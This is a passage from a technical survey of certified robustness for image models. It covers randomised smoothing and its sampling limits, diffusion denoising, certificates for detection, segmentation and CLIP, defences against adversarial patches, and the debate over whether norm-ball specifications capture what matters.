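R is the largest radius that can be proved from p and σ alone, because the classifier could itself be a half-space. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of the probability of A under noise is a function of x with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, so R, like the radius in a Lipschitz certificate, is a value divided by a Lipschitz constant. Smoothing gets this constant from averaging, so it needs no orthogonal layers.

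### Certifying one photograph

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. (Reusing the first batch would bias the count in A's favour.)
3. Compute a lower bound on p by the Clopper–Pearson method. This is the value of p at which a count at least this high would have a probability of only α, set to 0.001.
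4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

For any image, the chance that this procedure issues a false certificate is at most α. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A and σ is 0.5, using the bound on p instead of 0.99 reduces the certified radius by less than 0.02. The reduction is larger when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies get the label A, the bound is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The certified radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that returns A on every possible input. This limit rises very slowly as n increases.

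| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying one image requires 100,100 forward passes, which took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius.

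Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, object that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the rate would take many more samples. The first point is fair, since 50 false certificates among 50,000 images would be consistent with α = 0.001. The second is weaker than it sounds, because for a unanimous vote, cutting α from 0.001 to 0.000001 requires only twice as many samples at the same radius. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the same cut in α lowers the cap on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

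Randomised smoothing can treat the network as a black box, but its guarantee requires every noisy copy to be counted. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and take the vote among the rest. If nine copies in ten are discarded and 90% of the remainder vote for A, only 9% of all copies were kept and voted for A. Using 0.9 in the formula is then a mistake, because the share of copies kept can change as the image changes. In one of their examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside such radii in a filter that other researchers had released. The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total.

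### Removing the noise first

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, while the radius of 1.16 from the example above, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each pixel value by less than one grey level. Ordinary networks do badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier, but they still had to train the denoiser.

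Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed that step in 2022 by using an existing diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels, and normally generate a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Carlini's group chose the level that matched σ, rescaled the noisy image for that level, and subtracted all the estimated noise at once. An ordinary classifier then labelled the result. The theorem still applies because f can be any classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined.

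Taking more denoising steps makes the picture sharper but does not reliably help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that on ImageNet the extra steps add randomness, which lowers clean accuracy. Extra steps also take time. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) timed one multi-step method at more than 52 minutes per image in its most accurate setting.

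### ImageNet results

The highest certified accuracies come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). They noticed that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. For each training image, they take a gradient step to find noise that makes this error especially misleading, then fine-tune the classifier on the result. Lei and colleagues instead trained a single network to do the work of both denoiser and classifier. It first learns to represent an image almost identically at neighbouring noise levels, then learns the labels.

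A fixed σ forces a compromise, since a small σ cannot certify large radii and a large one destroys detail. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ depend on the image. The original proof fails if σ differs between x and an altered image nearby, because the two votes would then use different amounts of noise. Sun and colleagues proved that σ only has to be constant near x, and they formalised their proofs in Lean. A second smoothed network chooses σ, and smoothing certifies that choice within one radius and the label within another. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

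| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini's one-step denoising, fine-tuned | 76% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |

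These figures are far higher than LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1, though LipNeXt's certificates carry no probability of error. Except in the last row, the figures also make the methods look slightly better than they are, because each entry uses the noise level that does best at that radius. For example, the classifier Hedayatnia and colleagues used to reach 40% at radius 2 has a clean accuracy of 68%, not 79%.

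The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error on their 64% is about nine points either way. Lei and colleagues used 500. The results also depend on the choice of classifier and test images. At radius 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 54% for Carlini's method without fine-tuning, while Lei and colleagues report 41.4%.

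On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' adaptive classifier scored below the better of two fixed noise levels at every radius they tested. With σ fixed at 0.5 and no fine-tuning, Carlini's method certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, more than the adaptive classifier at both radii, but none at radius 2. With σ fixed at 1, it certified 24.0% at radius 2, but its clean accuracy was only 56.0%. Multiscale, an earlier input-dependent method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, certified 25.2% at radius 2 with a clean accuracy of 75.0%, but only 41.0% at radius 1. Input-dependent noise is attractive because a single system can give reasonable results across the whole range of radii.

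### Faster certificates

Lei and colleagues achieved the largest clear reduction in certification time without changing the proof. With 10,000 noisy copies, their smaller network certifies an image in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for one-step denoising. It is faster because it needs no separate diffusion model. It certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5.

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling, but they change what the certificate means. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict how the vote would turn out, then uses conformal calibration to measure that network's errors on held-out images and set a safety margin. The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues holds for every image separately, whereas a conformal guarantee normally holds on average over new images from the same source as the calibration set. An image that an attacker has altered does not come from that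 source.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean image. They treat most of the network as linear near that image, estimate how noise would spread the scores, and sample from that approximation. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and describe the robustness guarantee as formal. But their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network, and deep networks are far from linear over noise of this size. Without a bound on that difference, the result is better seen as an estimate of the radius than as a certificate.

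### What the noise costs

Smoothing lowers accuracy even without an attack. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 labelled 67% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Denoising has reduced this loss but not eliminated it. The large BEiT classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* has an accuracy of 88.6% without noise. Sun and colleagues smoothed a BEiT model of the same kind and measured accuracies of 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.

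Many papers hide this trade-off by summarising a method with its average certified radius, the mean over all test images with misclassified images counted as zero. Because Φ⁻¹ rises without limit as p approaches 1, a method can raise its average by becoming more certain on images that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.77 on a hard image adds slightly less, even though it gives a certificate to an image that had none.

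A classifier that labels every image a cat is right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and can certify those images at a radius of 3.81σ. Its average certified radius is therefore 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ grows. Comparing methods at the same σ removes this effect, but easy images can still dominate the average. Certified accuracy at several stated radii is more informative than the average radius.

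### The barrier for other norms

The theorem certifies robustness within ℓ2 balls, while most attacks on ImageNet use ℓ∞. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For ImageNet √d is about 388, so the 29% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at ℓ2 radius 3 also holds for ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.97 grey levels. Covering the usual four grey levels requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.09. With 100,000 samples the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 1.6 times the full range from black to white.

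Choosing a different kind of noise does not avoid this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a limit for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each value. For any ℓp norm whose exponent p is above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as the simple conversion from ℓ2, so Gaussian noise is about as good as any in the class.

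*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any noise distribution to guarantee ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, the typical noise on 99% of pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of pixels. The amount of noise required also depends on the gap between the scores of the top two classes, but in large enough images it hides the useful information.

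Dimension is less of a problem for ℓ2 certification than some statements suggest. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

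Cohen and colleagues add that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by four. If the small image is enough to recognise the object, σ can be four times larger at the higher resolution, so the certified change per pixel stays the same instead of shrinking. This weakens the barrier when the extra pixels are redundant, but it does not make noise on a standard ImageNet input easier to tolerate.

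### Using more than the vote

Both impossibility results assume that the proof uses little information about the network. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the dimensional limit holds for methods that use only the information in the Neyman–Pearson argument. The worst case in that argument is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and real networks may have very different boundaries. A proof that rules out this case could certify a larger radius for the same network.

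The 2023 paper describes double sampling as a possible answer. It collects votes under a second noise distribution, and because a half-space that fits the first vote may not fit the second, fewer bad cases remain. The method still treats the network as a black box, but it needs more samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses local Lipschitz continuity instead. If the network's scores cannot change abruptly near x, the sharp boundary of the worst case cannot occur there. The paper presents this as a way to narrow the gap between the radii that smoothing certifies and those at which attacks succeed. But this requires a bound on how fast the scores change, which brings back part of the difficulty that smoothing avoided.

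*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel its own noise level, so that a network can keep detail where it needs it. The certified region is then a ball stretched further along pixels with more noise. The largest ordinary ball inside this region depends on the pixel with the least noise, so a system can gain a good deal of certified volume but little protection against an attacker who concentrates on that pixel. For ℓ∞ with Gaussian noise, the paper's formula still divides by √d.

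### Probabilistic robustness

The quantity p is also of interest by itself. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of a network at x as the probability that it gives the right label after a random change drawn from a stated distribution. Smoothing estimates almost the same quantity, then uses it to prove that a different classifier, the majority vote, keeps its label under every sufficiently small change to x. Probabilistic robustness provides no such guarantee, and a network with p = 0.999 can still have an adversarial example very close to x that random draws may never hit.

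Probabilistic robustness, the weaker property, suits risks that involve no attacker, such as a camera out of focus or a change in lighting. Anyone who can simulate the disturbance can measure it on the unmodified network. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested ResNet-18, a small residual network, on sorting images of bowel tissue into nine classes. It classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50, a larger network, had higher clean accuracy but was hardly more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%. Such figures could help a hospital decide which scans to retake, whereas a certificate for a tiny norm ball would not.

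*PRBench* compares ways of improving robustness to random changes, using 229 models trained on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both this and worst-case robustness. Training aimed at random changes did not provide worst-case robustness, but it kept clean accuracy higher, which may matter more where nobody is attacking. Very low failure rates still take many trials to establish by simple sampling. A tester needs about three million trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one random change in a million.

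## Detection, segmentation and vision-language models

A classifier returns one label, so a certificate for it only has to show that the label stays the same. But an object detector lists boxes with labels, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a vision-language model compares the image with text its user supplies. Few users need every number in these outputs to stay the same, so researchers have to define which changes are harmless before they can prove that no others occur.

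### Object detection

A detector draws a rectangular box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. Most detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects, then use a filtering step called non-maximum suppression to keep the most confident box and discard others that overlap it heavily. An attacker can move a box, change its label, remove it or add one where there is no object.

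The usual test of a box's position is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so a box can move a little and still pass. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, the prediction matches it, and provably no attack can move any edge by more than 10 pixels. The worst case is a box of 80 by 80 pixels, whose IoU of 0.64 still passes. For an object 20 pixels across, the same bound does not guarantee a correct detection, because opposite edges could meet and leave no box at all.

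*VerifIoU* (2024) applies interval bounds to a network that draws a single box around a runway. The difficulty is computing bounds on the IoU from the intervals for the box's four edges. In the 100-pixel example, bounding each operation separately gives a shared area of at least 6,400 pixels and a combined area of up to 18,000. These extremes can't occur together, but dividing one by the other gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the IoU, so the proof fails. Bounding the formula as a whole avoids this problem, and it gave better results on the runway network. The exact minimum is easy to find by checking the 16 combinations of the ends of the four edges' ranges. This is enough because once the IoU starts to fall as an edge moves in one direction, it never rises again, so its lowest value is always at an end of that edge's range.

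*VerifIoU* leaves the computational problem of verifying non-maximum suppression and standard detectors such as YOLO to future work. It also leaves open two questions that faster verification cannot resolve, namely how far away a runway may be before the detector no longer has to be stable, and which IoU threshold to require.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, built the first certified defence for detectors by adapting randomised smoothing. A majority vote doesn't work for coordinates, which can take any value, and a few extreme outputs can drag an average a long way. They therefore ran the detector on many noisy copies of the image and took the median of each coordinate. The smoothing theorem limits how much an attack can change the share of copies in which a coordinate falls below a given value. For noise of standard deviation σ and an attack of ℓ2 length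 below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With the paper's values, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If an edge falls in nearly the same place in most noisy copies, the two percentiles are close together and the edge can't move far.

Taking a median across noisy copies of an image only makes sense if the boxes correspond. A detector's list of boxes varies in length and has no fixed order, so the second box might be a dog in one copy and a car in the next. Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes by position and kept separate lists for each label and each region of the image, so that a dog detected in only some copies does not shift the cars' places in their list. They treated the label as a fifth coordinate and certified it only if its upper and lower bounds were equal.

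They tested the method on YOLOv3 with 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and 2,000 noisy copies of each. Even without an attack, the method lowered average precision, a score that rewards finding the objects and penalises false boxes, from 48.7% to 32.0%. The guaranteed average precision was 4.2% at a radius of 0.36. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of that size alters each value by less than a quarter of a grey level, and on larger images it alters each value even less.

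Part of the loss comes from how detections are grouped into lists. Without the separate lists, the guaranteed score was only 1.2%. An attack lowered the share of objects found by just 1.1 percentage points, which Chiang and colleagues took as a sign that the bound is loose. That is plausible, but the attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five noise samples per gradient.

*COMMIT* (2024) extends median smoothing to systems that combine several sensors and return a 3D box. It bounds the box's six position and size values and its angle, then derives a lower bound on the overlap in volume. It considers only the vehicle in front, so, like *VerifIoU*, it does not need to match two lists of boxes.

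The 2026 verification competition had a YOLO benchmark that avoids the matching problem in another way. The network is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas YOLOv2 normally takes 416 by 416. It divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 845 in all. A property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one of these boxes still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties and left six undecided, and that no verifier found a counterexample. SuperSimple, a basic verifier that doesn't split the problem into cases, proved eight.

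Those results show that bound propagation can handle a detector's output format, at least in a small network. But the property is weak because it concerns the raw output before non-maximum suppression and allows any number of false boxes. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every cell would satisfy it for every image of a pedestrian. A guarantee against missed objects is still useful for emergency braking, where a missed pedestrian is probably worse than a false one, but it would not stop an attacker from making a car brake unnecessarily.

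### Segmentation

In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) certify the label of each pixel separately. They also considered the strictest requirement for a segmentation network, that the whole map of labels stays the same, by treating each complete map as a single label and taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. This fails because noise nearly always changes the label of some pixel, so no map gets a majority.

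With so many claims, some will be false by chance. An image from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. If each pixel's claim had a 0.001 probability of error, an image could contain about 2,100 false claims on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of even one false claim below 0.001 by limiting each claim's error probability to 0.001 divided by the number of pixels, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

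The method of Fischer and colleagues makes this practical by abstaining on individual pixels. It labels a pixel only if a statistical test shows that more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies would agree on the label. Every labelled pixel has the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). If τ is 0.75 and the method samples 100 noisy copies, a pixel passes the Bonferroni test when at least 98 agree. If τ is 0.95, a pixel needs at least 419 copies to pass, even if they all agree. The main experiments used the Holm correction, which starts from the same strict significance level and relaxes it slightly after each pixel that passes.

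| Dataset and network | ℓ2 radius | Pixels correct | Mean IoU | Pixels abstaining | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary | – | 97% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Cityscapes, smoothed, full size | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| Cityscapes, smoothed, quarter scale | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 s |
| Pascal Context, ordinary | – | 77% | 0.42 | 0% | 0.2 s |
| Pascal Context, smoothed, full size | 0.17 | 55% | 0.22 | 22% | 19 s |
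| Pascal Context, smoothed, quarter scale | 0.82 | 10% | 0.00 | 61% | 33 s |

The 88% for Cityscapes is less impressive than it looks next to the certified accuracies for ImageNet, because a radius of 0.17 spread evenly over such a large image changes each value by less than a fiftieth of a grey level. Pixel accuracy also favours large, easy regions such as road and sky. Mean IoU, which compares the predicted and true regions for each class and weights every class equally, fell much further. The method abstains mostly on pixels where classes meet, and a distant pedestrian may consist almost entirely of such pixels. Using more noisy copies would reduce the abstentions caused by the strict test, but someone would still have to decide how many uncertain pixels on a pedestrian are too many.

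*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) falls back on a broader class when a pixel's exact class is unstable, rather than abstaining. For example, a pixel might be certified as part of a vehicle but not as part of a car. A planner can use the broader label, provided that it treats all vehicles alike.

Another approach is to make one claim about the whole image. A presentation at ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, addresses how low pixel accuracy can fall under a change of ℓ2 length 0.25, and how large a change is needed to lower it by 30%. It uses Lipschitz networks, which limit how much the scores can move when the image changes. Suppose the scores for all pixels, taken together, have Lipschitz constant 1, and the top two scores differ by 0.1 at every pixel. Changing one pixel's label means moving its scores by at least 0.1/√2,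 or about 0.07. An attack of length 0.25 might therefore change any single label, so certifying each pixel separately would certify none of them. But the squares of the movements add up across pixels, so changing k labels requires a total movement of at least 0.07√k. The attack can move the scores by at most 0.25 in total, so it can change at most 12 labels.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that certificates from Lipschitz networks are fast enough for real-time use, but that these networks find it difficult to match the accuracy of smoothed networks that use many noisy copies of the input or a diffusion model. Classifiers have the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

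A third line of work considers random changes instead of the worst case. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues presented a method that draws random changes from an allowed set and records, for each one, the largest scaled movement of any network score at any pixel. Because this single number covers the whole image, the method doesn't need to correct for making millions of claims. If the limit is set at the second-largest value from 8,000 runs, there is 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of further random changes will stay within it. A pixel counts as robust if its label can't change while the scores stay within their limits, and as unknown if more than one label is possible.

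A single limit on millions of scores is usually very loose, so the method first approximates the scores and applies the limit only to the approximation's error. The original version trained a small network to approximate the scores, and could therefore handle changes to only a limited number of pixels. The follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), approximates each output by a weighted average of sampled outputs, which allows changes to the whole image. It took 5.6 to 18.3 minutes on average for networks with 5 to 15 million weights, on chest X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes.

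The guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues covers random draws from the set of allowed changes, and up to one draw in a thousand may fall outside the limits. The method therefore measures probabilistic robustness for a whole image and does not certify robustness against an attacker, although they describe the changes as adversarial.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images using labels the user supplies rather than a fixed list. One network turns an image into a vector (an embedding) and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each possible label, and the model picks the label whose description has the vector closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the user's labels.

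Once the user fixes the list of descriptions, CLIP is an ordinary classifier and the smoothing theorem applies unchanged, but the certificate holds only for that list. If an image of a husky has a certificate for "dog" against "cat" and "horse", adding "wolf" to the list can invalidate it, even though the image and the network are the same. A switch from "dog" to "husky" may or may not be an error, depending on what the user wants to know.

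The computation needed for a new list of descriptions is easier to reduce. A program can store the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies of an image and compare them with new descriptions without running the image network again. In 2023 Ashutosh Nirala and colleagues made certification for new prompts about a hundred times faster by storing earlier results and reusing certificates for similar prompts. Someone who tries many lists on the same noisy copies must correct for multiple claims, as in segmentation.

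A certificate for every possible list would have to bound the embedding itself. Let u be the image's embedding and let t_A and t_B be the vectors for two descriptions, all scaled to length 1. If no allowed change moves u by more than r, description A stays ahead of B as long as

u·(t_A − t_B) > r‖t_A − t_B‖.

Smoothing can provide such an r. When the image changes by δ, the average embedding over noisy copies moves by at most about 0.8‖δ‖/σ. This bound is valid for any text, but it is weak. If σ is 0.5, the average embedding scores 0.05 higher with A than with the other text, and the two text vectors are 0.7 apart, the certified radius is about 0.045. At the same noise level, a vote on a fixed list certifies a radius of 1.16 if 99% of the copies agree. Averages do badly here, as they do with boxes, because the bound has to allow for the full range of possible outputs.

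Models that write free text raise a further problem, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. In 2025 Emmanouil Seferis and colleagues proposed using a second system to sort answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and applying smoothing to those classes. The proof then requires a bound on how often the second system misclassifies an answer. Sorting makes the output manageable, but it leaves the definition of correctness to another model, whose mistakes are also hard to bound.

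Much of the work on robust CLIP models offers no certificate. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP's image network so that an attacked image's embedding stays close to the original network's embedding of the clean image. It also limits how far the embeddings of clean images may drift, which reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy. Because the training finds its attacks with PGD, it doesn't prove a limit on how far an attack can move an embedding, which is the r in the formula above. The evaluation measures accuracy under attack, which doesn't prove a limit either. The paper does show that if a clean image's embedding obeys the drift limit ρ, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, one of the paper's settings, this is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound applies only to clean images, and training doesn't ensure that new images obey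 the drift limit.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small area in which an attacker may change every pixel to any value, such as a printed sticker in the scene. Norm balls describe this attack poorly. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 2% of an ImageNet input but can change it by an ℓ2 distance of 55, far beyond any radius that smoothing can certify on such images. But patches are easier to defend against in one respect, because a mask that covers the patch removes its influence completely.

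PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds a proof on this. A 32-by-32 patch can occupy 37,249 positions in a 224-by-224 image, but 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. The defence classifies the image under each mask in turn:

1. If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every second mask to it. If the prediction stays the same under all the second masks, return it.
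3. If no dissenting prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that covers it, with or without a second mask, so if all predictions agree they must be correct. If the majority is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and passes the test in step 2. A wrong minority label always fails that test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

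Like smoothing, the argument treats the classifier as a black box, but its certificates have no probability of error. It requires checking 666 different single masks and pairs of masks, far fewer than the 100,000 noisy copies used for a typical smoothing certificate. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

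Those figures assume a single patch and a known upper limit on its size. A larger patch needs larger masks, which hide more of the object. Two patches would require masks in groups of up to four, raising the number of masked images to check from 666 to 66,711. More computing power would help with checking the extra images, but the classifier would still have to recognise the object with up to a third of the image hidden.

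Masking is harder to use in a detector because a mask that covers a small object hides it as effectively as an attacker could. ObjectSeeker (Xiang et al., 2022) runs a detector on many masked versions of the image and combines the boxes. It certifies that a patch can't make a given object disappear from the output. As in the YOLO benchmark, the attacker may still be able to add false boxes.

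## The case that the property worth proving has not been stated

Anyone who certifies an object detector has to decide which changes to its output are harmless. Some researchers think that certifying even a plain classifier involves a harder, unsolved problem, which is deciding which changes to its input are harmless. They accept the proofs in the previous sections but doubt that users can learn what they want to know from a proof about a norm ball, however fast the verifier is.

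### A complete definition would be a classifier

Every formal proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do on which inputs. Engineers can write one for a small control network. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified take five measurements, including the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, so a rule is a set of ranges. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict.

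Single pixel values have no such meaning. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) considers the rule that a self-driving car must detect every pedestrian, whatever the weather or camera angle. Stating this rule formally would require describing all possible images that contain pedestrians and saying where the pedestrians are. Nobody can do this, and a method that found the pedestrians in any image without mistakes would already do the network's job. Similarly, a formula that was true of exactly those images that show a cat could be used to classify them, so there would be little reason to train a network.

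The argument has one gap, because a definition can be much easier to state than to compute with. "These two primes multiply to n" is a complete specification for a program that factors n, and checking it is far easier than finding the primes. There might be a short definition of a cat that is useless as a program but good enough for a proof. So far nobody has found one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes people from other objects. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) still considered it often impractical, if not impossible, to specify what a network should do with images.

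*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes a rule for car makers that follows from this: developers should write an ordinary program for any safety requirement that can be completely specified, and use machine learning only where no complete specification exists.

### Norm balls as a substitute

Researchers work around the missing definition by reusing labels people have already given. If someone has labelled x a cat, images very close to x are presumably cats too, so the classifier must return "cat" for all of them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as label propagation. The method extends the label to a huge number of new images, but only to ones nearly the same as x.

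*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) showed that on MNIST, proofs about balls around the training images covered none of the test images, because a new digit can be much further from the nearest training digit than an adversarial example is. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this approach "extremely overfitted".

Geng and colleagues tried taking the specification from the network itself. For each digit, they recorded which units were on or off for most training images of that digit. They then proved that every input with the same pattern gets that digit's label, which covered up to 84% of the test images. But this proof only shows that the network labels inputs with the same pattern consistently. If the network has learned the wrong features for a 7, the pattern will contain the same mistake. One test image officially labeled 7 fits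 the verified pattern for 1, and the proof cannot establish which label is correct.

Poor coverage matters less for a system that certifies each new photograph as it arrives, as randomised smoothing can. However, the certificate doesn't show that the label is right.

### Attacks outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real system that matched each kind.

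| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam sent as a picture |
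| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop it or film it from a television, since their viewers will accept obvious changes. A subtle change would help some attackers, but Gilmer and colleagues found none who needed one. The literature usually gives the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could also knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A better classifier would not prevent this, so the car has to be safe even when it sees no sign.

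They also tested whether robustness inside a ball carries over to other changes. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 it was trained for. One attack freely changed any pixel more than two steps from a bright one. The digits were still readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no information about the network and caused an error after a median of six attempts.

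This evidence comes from one network on an easy dataset. A developer could add both attacks to the training, but the next attacker could then choose a different one. A larger ball would not solve the problem either, because a ball big enough to contain the images with altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to alter it. They can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which raises ordinary test error should count as making a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many networks, as gradient attacks show them to be. The right balance between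 clean accuracy and robustness then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison in the paper, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Images that no longer fit their label

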